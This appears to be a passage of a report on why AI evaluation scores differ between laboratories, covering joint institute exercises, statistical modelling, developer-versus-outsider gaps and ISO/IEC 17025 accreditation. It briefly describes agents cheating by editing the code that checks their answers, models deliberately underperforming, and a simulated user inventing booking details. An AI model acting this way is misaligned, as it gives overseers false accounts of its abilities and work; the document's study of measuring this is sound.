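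The two models' other settings may explain why they responded differently. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens at each step, and a second filter removed the least likely of those. Model E had neither restriction. The list of baseline settings didn't include these filters, so a laboratory could match every listed setting and still get a different result for Model F at a high temperature.

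The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not much better than five. Single attempts were very unreliable. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39.

Agents solved many tasks on some attempts but not others, so the choice of score matters a great deal. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an average success rate of 10%, but a 65% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. The institutes suggested that future exercises consider the second kind of score, called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. It is arguably more relevant for a hacker who can keep trying. A laboratory that reported pass@10 could not sensibly compare its figure with another laboratory's average, even if both had identical transcripts.

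Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional Cybench successes for Model E, even though the model had run out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts. It mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. Model F tended to give up long before it reached the limit.

The institutes also estimated how the agents would have done with smaller token limits, by counting an attempt as successful only if it had succeeded within the limit. Neither model gained much beyond 1 million tokens. This probably doesn't apply to stronger agents, which may make good use of a long run. The institutes warned that a low limit could understate their abilities, and advised evaluators to check success rates at several limits before a full test.

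### Faults in the virtual machines

Some of the failures had little to do with the models' ability. The institutes searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout", and found signs of faults in the virtual machine in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. On one task, both models failed all ten times, and the virtual machine could not reach an internet file that the institutes could open in an ordinary browser. The instructions for another task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

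Faults on this scale could have changed which model scored higher. At temperature 1.0, the published Intercode scores were about 57% for Model F and 68% for Model E. If every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, Model F would have scored about 74% and Model E about 72%. The true effect was surely smaller, because an agent can cause a timeout by writing slow code, and the institutes said that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways. Even so, a laboratory with better internet access in its virtual machines could get a noticeably higher score for the same model at the same settings.

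The institutes recommended checking that every task can be solved and considering whether to exclude tasks where faults repeatedly cause failures. Unless laboratories agree on the exclusions, two careful evaluators might drop different tasks and end up with different benchmarks.

### Separating the causes with HiBayES

To separate these effects, the institutes used *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from UK AISI (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for evaluations with a nested structure, in which attempts belong to tasks and tasks belong to benchmarks. Ten attempts at one task provide much less information about an agent's general ability than single attempts at ten tasks, and an analysis that treats them alike will overstate the certainty of its results.

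In simplified form, the version that fitted the data best can be written as:

k ~ Beta-Binomial(n, p, κ)

logit(p) = α + benchmark + task + model + settings + (model × temperature)

Here k is the number of successes in n attempts, p is the average chance of success and α is the overall level. The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), lets the effects add up without pushing p below 0 or above 1. The last term lets temperature affect one model more than the other. The parameter κ lets results vary more than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026) that repeated evaluations often show this extra variation, especially with agents.

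HiBayES also uses "partial pooling". If an agent fails a task ten times out of ten, the raw estimate of its chance of success is zero. Ten failures do not prove that the task is impossible, so the model moves the estimate slightly towards the results for similar tasks. The output is a range of plausible values for each effect. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) supports this approach, finding that methods which ignored the nesting gave biased estimates and could produce false differences between models.

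In the joint exercise, the choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on success. Model E tended to do better than Model F, and higher temperatures reduced Model E's performance. Changing the prompt or removing one of the tools had no significant effect. On Intercode, however, Model E's average fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with a prompt that asked for more reasoning, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with a different prompt. HiBayES estimated the effect of prompts across both models and both benchmarks, and scores on Cybench were too low to change much.

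The formula has no term for the laboratory. Adding one, as in the ISO 5725 model, would have been simple if the data recorded which institute ran each attempt. With only three laboratories, the estimate would have been very imprecise, but it would have been the first such estimate for agents.

A regulator also cannot use HiBayES to determine whether the tasks represent the real risk. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the framework does not define an operational profile, the mix of tasks a system will face in use.

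### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

A 2026 evaluation by the Singapore and Korean institutes comes closest to a published comparison between laboratories for agent testing. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues tested whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary office work, without an attacker. In one scenario, an agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and send out the notes from the previous meeting. The notes record that the agent's employer is considering suing that company, which the agent should share only with colleagues.

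Each institute designed six scenarios, and both ran all twelve with the same three models, ten times per model. They used the same grading criteria and the same judge model, but they built their test software separately. Singapore limited an agent to 60 steps, and Korea limited it to 150 messages. The tools were not identical. In both set-ups a language model played the user, but it communicated with the agent in different ways.

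The table compares the institutes' results. A run was "fully correct and safe" if it met every criterion. The model labels do not carry over from the third exercise.

| Scenarios and model | Fully correct and safe, Singapore | Fully correct and safe, Korea | Correctness criteria met, Singapore | Correctness criteria met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's, Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
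| Singapore's, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 91.3% | 85.6% |
| Singapore's, Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Korea's, Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| Korea's, Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Korea's, Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 89.7% | 74.2% |

Five of the six pairs of "fully correct and safe" rates are within 5 points of each other, which is better agreement than one might expect from separately built software. The sixth pair, for Model B on Singapore's scenarios, differs by 23 points. If the 60 runs at each institute are treated as independent, that gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance even for the largest of six gaps. Almost all of Model B's runs on those scenarios were fully safe at both institutes, so the difference came from how often it completed the work correctly.

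The models also ranked differently by correctness on Korea's scenarios, with Model B scoring highest in Singapore's tests and Model A scoring highest in Korea's. Baek and colleagues concluded that scores are difficult to reproduce with independently built software, even after attempts to align the test environments.

Part of the disagreement may come from which runs each laboratory counted. Singapore excluded runs that hit its limit, including eight of Model C's 60 runs on Korea's scenarios, whereas Korea excluded none. If Singapore had counted those eight runs as meeting no criteria, Model C's score would have fallen from 89.7% to 79.0%, and the gap with Korea would have shrunk from about 15 points to 5. In Korea's tests, nine of Model C's runs met no correctness criteria. Perhaps the agent got stuck about equally often in both laboratories, but they recorded it differently.

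The simulated user, a model playing the customer, was another source of variation. In one run, the agent said it could not find the details of a flight booking, and the simulated user made up a confirmation number and flight times. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started acting as the assistant. An evaluator who tests agents this way has to check the behaviour of both models, and a fault in the simulated user may look like a fault in the agent.

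Human and automated grading agreed much more closely than in the third exercise. People reviewed a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the automated judge on 3 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs (0.7%) and 18 of 408 in Korea's (4.4%). The criteria were narrower this time. One, for example, was whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), which is much clearer than whether an agent disclosed sensitive information.

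These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 23% and 28%, which are for verdicts on whole runs. For whole runs, disagreement in Singapore's sample was 8.3%, or about 3 of 36 runs. The reviewers were also checking whether the judge had applied the criteria correctly, and they may have been more inclined to agree if they saw its verdicts first. The third exercise had kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheets for this reason.

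The remaining disagreements often concerned what counts as a test of safety. One agent had to summarise a set of software issues without revealing secrets in them, but read only the titles. The judge gave it credit for keeping the secrets safe, while the human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent had never seen any secrets. Such cases were more common in Korea's tests. On Singapore's scenarios, 12.8% of the safety criteria for Model A were not applicable in Korea's runs, compared with 2.1% in Singapore's. An agent that often fails early can look safe unless the evaluator also reports how many criteria were not applicable.

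### Why nobody graded the institutes

The Network has concentrated on written guidance since its third joint exercise and does not appear to have published a fourth. After the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, AISI said members would work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

The participants in the third exercise wanted to learn how to test agents, and they stated that model capabilities and test results were not their main focus. They withheld the models' names, so nobody outside the group can repeat the tests and compare scores. Singapore and Korea had a similar aim, and they treated the differences between their set-ups as part of the design, to observe the same problem under different conditions.

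None of the institutes explained why they did not grade one another, but the exercises gave them little basis for doing so. Nobody had established a correct score for any of the agents or set a maximum acceptable error in advance. The institutes also did different jobs, so grades for Singapore's test software and Kenya's Kiswahili annotations would not measure the same competence. When three institutes ran the same baseline, they used it to align their set-ups before changing the settings, and any institute that found a fault at that stage was supposed to fix it.

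Not ranking the institutes in the published report probably had a practical advantage too. The exercises depended on these government bodies sharing their transcripts and admitting to broken virtual machines, badly translated tools and inconsistent annotations. A ranking might have made them less open about such problems.

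## Developers and outside evaluators testing the same model

The government institutes planned their tests together, but a developer and an outside evaluator usually test a model separately. Readers can compare their results only if both publish a score on the same test, which rarely happens. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one party, and about 900 had scores from more than one.

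When several organisations do report the same measure, their scores often differ. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such groups of results, and 94 of them (52%) had a gap above a 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for chance, so this figure does not show that half of all outside tests contradict the first result. If a model gets about half the questions right, chance alone would often produce a gap that large on a 100-question test, but only about 2% of the time on a 1,000-question test.

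To explain a gap between two testers' results, a reader needs to know whether both used the same model version, harness, effort and scoring rule. Published results seldom include this information. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairings. The third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature and the maximum number of tokens, and the developers had filled in none. Some fields may have been blank because the software that collected the results could miss a setting given in a footnote. For tests of agents, however, two required fields (the evaluation plan and its limits) were blank in every result in the collection.

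### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, published its own result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). It scored o3 at about 10% (Dataconomy, 2025). Newer models do far better, so both scores are now only of historical interest, but the gap between them remains one of the best documented between a developer and an outside evaluator. The two tests may have differed in almost every respect.

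OpenAI tested the model on a set of 180 problems and Epoch used a different set of 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. At those sizes, the standard errors are about 3.2 points for OpenAI's score and 1.8 for Epoch's. A 15-point gap is therefore about four standard errors of the difference, and chance does not plausibly explain it.

Harder problems in the larger set could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set of 290 problems contained all 180 and o3 solved the same 45 again, it would have scored at least 15.5%, well above Epoch's figure.

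The two organisations also tested o3 with different amounts of computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 achieved its score in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer, for example to reason for longer or to choose among many attempts. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI's published results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's 10%. The two organisations may therefore have agreed about what o3 could do with modest computing power, and the public dispute was over the gap between OpenAI's score at aggressive settings and Epoch's at more ordinary ones.

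The model version and the harness may also have differed. The public release of o3 was "tuned for chat/product use", so Epoch AI may not have tested the same model that OpenAI tested in December. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, the part of the harness that organises the model's steps and tools. The same uncertainty surrounded o3-mini, a smaller model for which OpenAI reported 32%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's comment on that gap: "We lack full insight into their methods."

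Epoch AI also acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. Even without training on them, a team that knows what the problems look like can adjust its scaffold to suit them. Epoch kept some problems private, and the cleanest check would be to compare o3's score on those with its score on the problems OpenAI had seen, using the same harness.

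OpenAI later ran its ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. This arrangement removes one source of disagreement, because the developer cannot use a more generous scoring rule. But the developer still chooses the version, the harness and the effort, the three things most likely to have caused the gap for o3.

In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, as described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a model that solved all 50 problems correctly would have scored only 62%. Some of the errors were surely less serious, but scores from the first and second versions are still results on different tests.

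### Scores that nearly agree

Developers and outside evaluators sometimes publish similar scores for the same model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents carry out tasks at a computer's command line, Anthropic reported a score of 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from many developers, got 60% in its own run. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might benefit from a low score for Astra, so the closeness of the two scores is somewhat reassuring.

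A gap of 2.1 points is too small to need an explanation. For a model that succeeds about 59% of the time, each tester would need about 4,200 independent attempts for a gap that size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. By comparison, in the International Network's third joint exercise, each institute ran 400 attempts per model on the shared Cybench baseline.

The testers could have reached similar totals by different methods. The model might do better on tasks with many steps in one harness and on tasks that need a quick answer in the other, and these differences could cancel out, as the differences between the human graders and the judge model did in Japan's results. Comparing the results task by task would reveal this.

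Two matching figures may also come from a single measurement. Astra's score on the corrected Tier 4 problems of FrontierMath has appeared as 97.6% and, in OpenAI's announcement, as 98%. Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally bases its scores on the 41 private ones. Forty correct answers out of 41 is 97.6%, which rounds to 98%. The figures are therefore probably the same result rounded differently, and a regulator who treated them as a developer's claim and an independent confirmation would be counting one test twice.

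### One tester and two harnesses

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, published two scores for Astra on the same day in September 2026. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it must discover. People can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

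The context is the text that a model can take into account at one time. During a long game, the harness has to keep, summarise or drop each earlier move. An agent that loses its notes from the first few minutes may repeat the same experiments until it runs out of moves, even though it had already worked out the rules. Handling the context better could plausibly turn many of those failures into successes without changing the model.

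ARC Prize obtained both scores, so the 37-point gap cannot come from a difference between organisations. If OpenAI had published only the higher score and ARC Prize only the lower one, the gap would have looked like a serious dispute between a developer and an outside evaluator.

The general problem can be written with the ISO 5725 model used for the pilot's scores. There, the laboratory effect L included the lasting effects of a laboratory's harness. If the harness has its own term H, one score is

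Y = μ + L + H + E

where μ is the general mean and E is random error. When a developer (D) and an outside evaluator (O) each use their own harness, the expected gap between their scores is

(L_D − L_O) + (H_D − H_O)

and two scores are not enough to separate the parts. One additional test would do it. If the outside evaluator also ran the developer's harness, the difference between its own two scores would estimate H_D − H_O. Subtracting that from the original gap would leave L_D − L_O, the difference between the laboratories. This assumes that a harness has the same effect in both places, which a fourth test, with the developer running the evaluator's harness, could check.

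Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models, because no developer gets special software. The higher score is arguably more relevant to a regulator who wants to know what people could do with Astra, since a determined user would choose the better software. However, a developer that designs part of the harness might fit it to the test, and the score would then exaggerate what the model can do elsewhere. The prompts and tools in a standard harness may also happen to suit one company's models better than another's.

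Tests of agents are especially prone to this problem. Reuel told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variance each time. Outsiders also repeat agent tests least often. In the collection by Reuel and colleagues, 15.1% of agent benchmark results came only from the developer, compared with 0.8% of safety benchmark results.

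### How to count cheating

A scoring rule can change a finding even when everything else is the same. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 2026 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. A model cheats when it gets a passing mark without doing the work, for example by editing the program that checks its answer.

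For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a 40-hour task, succeeding honestly in three, cheating in four and failing in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If the tester excludes the cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. The task is therefore beyond the agent's 50% time horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and within it under the third. METR's lowest figure presumably corresponds to the first rule and its highest to the third.

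The effect is so large partly because METR fits a curve of success rates against the logarithm of task length. Where the curve is fairly flat, a small change in success rates causes a large shift in the point where it crosses 50%, and each step along the logarithmic scale multiplies the number of hours. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The two higher figures are therefore best read as signs that the model's abilities exceeded what the test could measure under those rules, not as evidence that it can do weeks of work alone.

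Each rule has reasonable arguments for it. A company that wants to use the model for programming gains nothing from a fake solution, so it would count cheating as failure. But the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been blocked, and a low figure could mislead a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating seems like a compromise, but the remaining attempts may not be typical, because an agent is more likely to cheat when the honest route is difficult. Giving all three figures, as METR does, is the most informative approach, although a law that applied above 40 hours would need to specify which figure to use.

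Two evaluators could also agree on the rule but disagree about which attempts it covers. If an agent finds the answer in a file the tester forgot to delete, it might have cheated or used the material it was given. Someone has to read the transcript and decide, with as much room to disagree as the graders had in the joint exercises.

### Whether two testers had the same model

A product name does not identify a model precisely enough for a comparison. Developers may give different checkpoints to different testers, and they often update a model after release without changing its name. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated computer network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10.

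It is tempting to conclude that the later checkpoint was twice as good at hacking, but the counts are too small to support this. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 9 successes in 20 runs as given and asks how the successes would fall between the two checkpoints if both were equally capable. The probability of 3 for the earlier checkpoint and 6 for the later one is

C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 0.15

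where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding all the splits that are at least as uneven, in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.37. Equally capable checkpoints would produce a difference this large more than a third of the time.

The test does not show that the checkpoints had the same success rate, either. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and about 26% to 88% for the later one. The data are consistent with anything from a slight decline to a very large improvement. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

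Suppose a developer had tested the first checkpoint and an outside evaluator the second. The gap between 30% and 60% could come from differences between the checkpoints, differences between the laboratories, or chance, and ten runs each would not be enough to tell these causes apart.

It takes work to identify which reports concern the same model. Reuel and colleagues had to match results that different sources listed as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4. The second name refers to a dated release, while the others could refer to any of several. Anyone can check whether two copies of an openly available model are identical by comparing the files, but an outside evaluator who reaches a model over the internet has to trust the developer to say which version is being tested.

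The version that the evaluator tests before release may also not be the one the public gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) recommend longer testing periods in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, but they acknowledge that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before its release. An evaluator who starts early therefore has more time, but the version being tested may be out of date by the end. They also want evaluators to keep access to a version after the developer has replaced it, because otherwise nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

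*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a finding should apply only to the version, components and conditions named in the record, and that an updated model should be reassessed. This would prevent a developer from using an old result to vouch for an updated model, but developers update their models so often that a full test each time could be very expensive. A cheaper approach would be to rerun a few of the original tasks after each update and carry out a full test only if the results changed. The Mythos Preview figures suggest that such a check would need dozens of runs, because ten could easily miss a doubling of the success rate.

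### What outside evaluators can see and do

Developers can usually test their own models under better conditions than outsiders can. Charnock and colleagues divide these conditions into access to the model, information about it and time, each of which can change the score.

The most obvious difference is whether the model's safeguards are on. A model with safeguards may refuse to help with a hacking task that it could easily complete. A developer can test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and can turn off the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. If an outside evaluator tests only the protected version, its score measures what a user can get past the safeguards, while the developer's score measures the underlying capability. Both scores are legitimate, but a reader could mistake the gap between them for an error.

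An evaluator who can read a model's intermediate reasoning may be able to tell whether the model failed a task because it refused, deliberately underperformed or could not do it. With only the wrong answer, the evaluator would record the same failure in all three cases.

Some forms of access also make scores more precise. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and developers can share these with evaluators as log-probabilities. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of choosing the right option on a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who sees only the answers would have to estimate this from many attempts, and after 25 the standard error would still be about 10 percentage points. An evaluator with log-probabilities could get the 60% from a single attempt, provided the model answers without reasoning first. The method helps less with long agent tasks, where success depends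 on thousands of tokens.

Computing power limits how many attempts an evaluator can run and how long each can last. Outsiders who have to use the public version of a model may also face rate limits, which Charnock and colleagues warn can prevent statistically significant results. A developer with its own data centres can run hundreds of long attempts, and the o3 gap shows how much this could affect results.

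Time is often the tightest restriction. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators frequently get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. According to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt their harness to the model or rerun tests that failed. Being unable to rerun tests matters particularly when results disagree. Singapore's institute discovered the error in its GSM8K score only after comparing logs and code with two other laboratories. An evaluator with a few days and no partner would probably have published the faulty score.

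Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that developers and evaluators can at least describe the conditions in the same terms:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests to several versions, including one without refusal training; read the reasoning; switch filters on and off | System prompt, available tools, general description of the training data, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
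| AL2 | Also train the model further, change how it chooses tokens, see log-probabilities | Also sampling settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The first level is meant to be the minimum for the most advanced models, but evaluators given only a week do not reach it. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide the second level without serious security risks. They found no case of an outside evaluator trying the third level's full internal access on a closed model. Their classification relies on public information, so developers may have granted more access than it shows.

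More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, access to log-probabilities can reduce the number of attempts that an evaluator with little time needs. But deeper access usually takes more time to use well, and some hidden behaviours can be detected only by inspecting the model's internal activity, however much documentation the evaluator has.

The AEF-1 standard also deals with these conditions. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote it in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and details of known vulnerabilities. If customers can train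 the model further, evaluators should be able to do so too.

AEF-1 does not specify which kinds of access each test needs, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about what was "sufficient". Its most useful part for comparing results is probably the list of questions about testing conditions that evaluators answer publicly. SecureBio disclosed under this standard how little time it had with Astra, but readers cannot calculate from the disclosure how much higher a score would have been after 20 days.

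Meeting the standard also does not make an evaluator's score comparable with the developer's. SecureBio follows AEF-1 and keeps a separate set of tasks private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents developers from running the same tasks to check the result. One solution is for the developer to supply the model and let the evaluator run the private tasks in both its own harness and the developer's.

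Developers that won't release their own results sometimes offer a general assurance instead. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI told it that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Only OpenAI saw both sets of results, so readers cannot tell whether they agreed closely or whether OpenAI's were too uncertain to contradict anything.

### The facts two reports must state

UK AISI says that agreement between institutes on good practice should make evaluations more comparable. Comparing two particular scores requires a fairly short list of details. As a minimum, Reuel and colleagues check whether reports give the temperature and the maximum number of tokens, plus the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits for agents. They note that this leaves out details such as the hardware and the random seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable. This check helps spot incomplete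 reports, but it would not have revealed the different problem sets in the o3 tests, the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview or METR's three ways of counting cheating.

Anyone who had the following seven facts would have caught all of them. The examples describe an imaginary evaluation of OpenAI's o4-mini. The settings for the test, harness, limits and scoring are mostly those Epoch AI publishes for FrontierMath, and the result is invented.

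| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test and who graded it | Epoch AI did both |
| Model version and safeguards | o4-mini-2025-04-16, high reasoning effort, standard safeguards |
| Test version and items used | FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2, all 41 private problems |
| Harness | Published code and prompt, with a Python tool |
| Effort | One attempt per problem, 1,000,000 tokens, forced to answer from 660,000 |
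| Scoring rule | 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong or missing one; cheating counts as wrong; no runs excluded |
| Result and uncertainty | 10 of 41 correct, 24.4%, standard error 6.7 points |

If two reports match on the first six facts except who ran the test, a reader can use them to check whether the laboratories agree. If the reports also differ on one other fact, such as the harness, any gap in scores reflects the combined effect of that difference and the change of laboratory. If they differ on two or more other facts, as in the o3 case, a reader cannot identify the cause from the scores alone.

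A report that meets this minimum may still not let somebody else repeat the test, which could require the full code and questions. An evaluator may have good reason to keep those private. The seven facts, however, would not normally help anybody build a weapon or break into a network. Charnock and colleagues point to existing templates that developers can use to describe their tests more fully without publishing dangerous information. Confidential model versions are harder to report because a developer may not want to reveal how many it has made, but it could give each one an arbitrary label and use the same label with every tester.

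## What ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation would demand of an AI evaluator

Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 17025 to judge whether a laboratory is competent to run its tests, which an evaluator's published test settings cannot show by themselves. The standard applies to any organisation that carries out laboratory activities, regardless of how many people it employs (ISO, 2017), so a six-person AI evaluator could seek accreditation. According to LIMSwiki's *ISO/IEC 17025*, the standard has much in common with the ISO 9000 quality management standards but adds requirements for competence. It began as a guide in 1978, and ISO confirmed the current 2017 edition in August 2023. No revision appears to be under way.

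The requirements of ISO/IEC 17025 are general enough to cover tests of both concrete and drinking water, and they do not mention AI. To see what they would mean in practice, suppose a laboratory wants accreditation for a test of autonomous cyber capability, meaning how well an AI agent can hack without human help. The test has 100 tasks in simulated networks, and the agent attempts each one five times. Customers need the result because a law restricts access to any model that completes at least half of a set of realistic hacking tasks. The laboratory, its figures and the law are invented.

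### The scope entry

An applicant starts by choosing an accreditation body and defining the tests and methods it wants in its scope, according to IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*. Standards Malaysia (2026) uses three columns for this in its schedule for an accredited software-testing laboratory. In the same format, the cyber test might look like this:

| Product tested | Type of test, property measured and range | Method and equipment |
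|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents that can run commands in a Linux shell | Autonomous cyber capability: percentage of attempts in which the agent finds the hidden flag without human help, averaged over 100 tasks. Range: 10% to 90% | In-house method CY-01, version 3: fixed task set and harness, five attempts per task, at most 5 million tokens per attempt, automatic scoring with human review of transcripts |

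The range matters because a test is a poor measure of models that solve almost everything or almost nothing. If an agent scored 96%, the laboratory would report "above 90%" and could not use the result to rank the agent against another strong model.

The entry leaves out a lot, including attacks on networks with human defenders and what a person could do with the model's help. *Testing Laboratories*, from South Korea's accreditation body KOLAS, describes accredited reports as ones that laboratories provide within their accredited scope. A laboratory that advertised itself as an "accredited AI evaluator" based on this entry would be misleading its customers.

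### Staff, impartiality and equipment

Clause 4.1 requires the laboratory to keep looking for threats to its impartiality and to remove or reduce them. It does not bar the developer from paying for the test. Elicitation creates a less obvious threat than payment, because a laboratory that hopes for repeat business could stop improving its prompts a little early without readers of the score knowing. The cyber laboratory should therefore set the number of hours and attempts it will spend on elicitation before it sees any results.

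Clause 6.2 requires the laboratory to decide what competence each job needs, check that staff have it and authorise them to do the work. No recognised qualification exists for these jobs, so the laboratory would have to write its own criteria. It could ask a new engineer to set up the test for an openly available model and compare the score with colleagues' scores. A new reviewer could mark 50 old transcripts before working on live ones. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding such exercises in routine work, because people may take more care when they know somebody is checking.

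Clause 6.3 requires the laboratory to monitor any conditions that could spoil a result. In a chemistry laboratory these might be temperature and dust. For an AI agent they include internet access, server load and missing files. Faults of this kind appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts in the third joint exercise. The cyber laboratory would log the state of each virtual machine and rerun every attempt with a fault, including the successful ones, because rerunning only the failures would raise the score.

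The clause protects test results from the effects of the surroundings. A hacking test must also prevent the agent from harming systems outside the test, and a regulator would need separate rules for that.

Under clause 6.4, equipment includes software, so the laboratory would need to check the harness, the scoring code and any judge model before use and after every change. This is especially difficult for a judge model accessed over the internet, because its supplier can change it at any time. The laboratory would do better to run a fixed copy itself.

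The tasks are equipment too, and a leak damages them because a model trained on the solutions will get a score that overstates its ability. NIST set up its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme partly for this reason. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the programme tests models on data that developers have not seen, beginning with image analysis.

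### Traceability without a unit of capability

The traceability requirement in clause 6.5 is the hardest to apply to AI evaluation. A laboratory must be able to link its result to a reference through an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty. For example, a chemistry laboratory checks its balance against metal weights, which have been calibrated against more accurate weights, in a chain that ends at the definition of the kilogram.

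Hacking ability has no standard unit comparable to the kilogram. Any laboratory can correctly report 280 successes in 500 attempts as 56%, but the tasks have no standard difficulty, so that score cannot be converted into a score on another laboratory's tasks. METR's time horizons also depend on which people METR timed and how skilled they were, although they look more like a physical measurement because they are in hours.

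When traceability to the international system of units is not technically possible, as here, the standard lets a laboratory use certified reference materials or a clearly described procedure that others accept as suitable. Octane ratings have long worked in a similar way. A laboratory runs the petrol in a standard engine and compares its knocking with that of blends of two reference fuels, one defined as 0 and the other as 100. The rating has little meaning apart from the engine and the fuels, but refineries around the world can agree on it.

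An equivalent for AI would be a fixed harness, a fixed set of tasks and several openly available reference models. Every laboratory could run identical copies of these models and report a new model's score relative to the reference scores. This seems workable and would reveal many faults in a laboratory's set-up, but it would not show whether the tasks were good.

Evaluators would also have to agree on the procedure, which they have not yet done. The UK has at least given the work to suitable organisations. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the National Physical Laboratory (the country's measurement institute) and UK AISI are leading on measurement alongside a new AI Centre for Measurement.

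### The validation file

Clause 7.2 lets a laboratory use a method that it developed itself, provided it validates the method and keeps the evidence. This is helpful for AI evaluators, who would otherwise have to wait for a standard method. The laboratory's file might contain the following:

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can every task be solved? | Experts who did not write the tasks attempt them in the virtual machines | They solved 97. The laboratory repaired the other 3 and tested them again |
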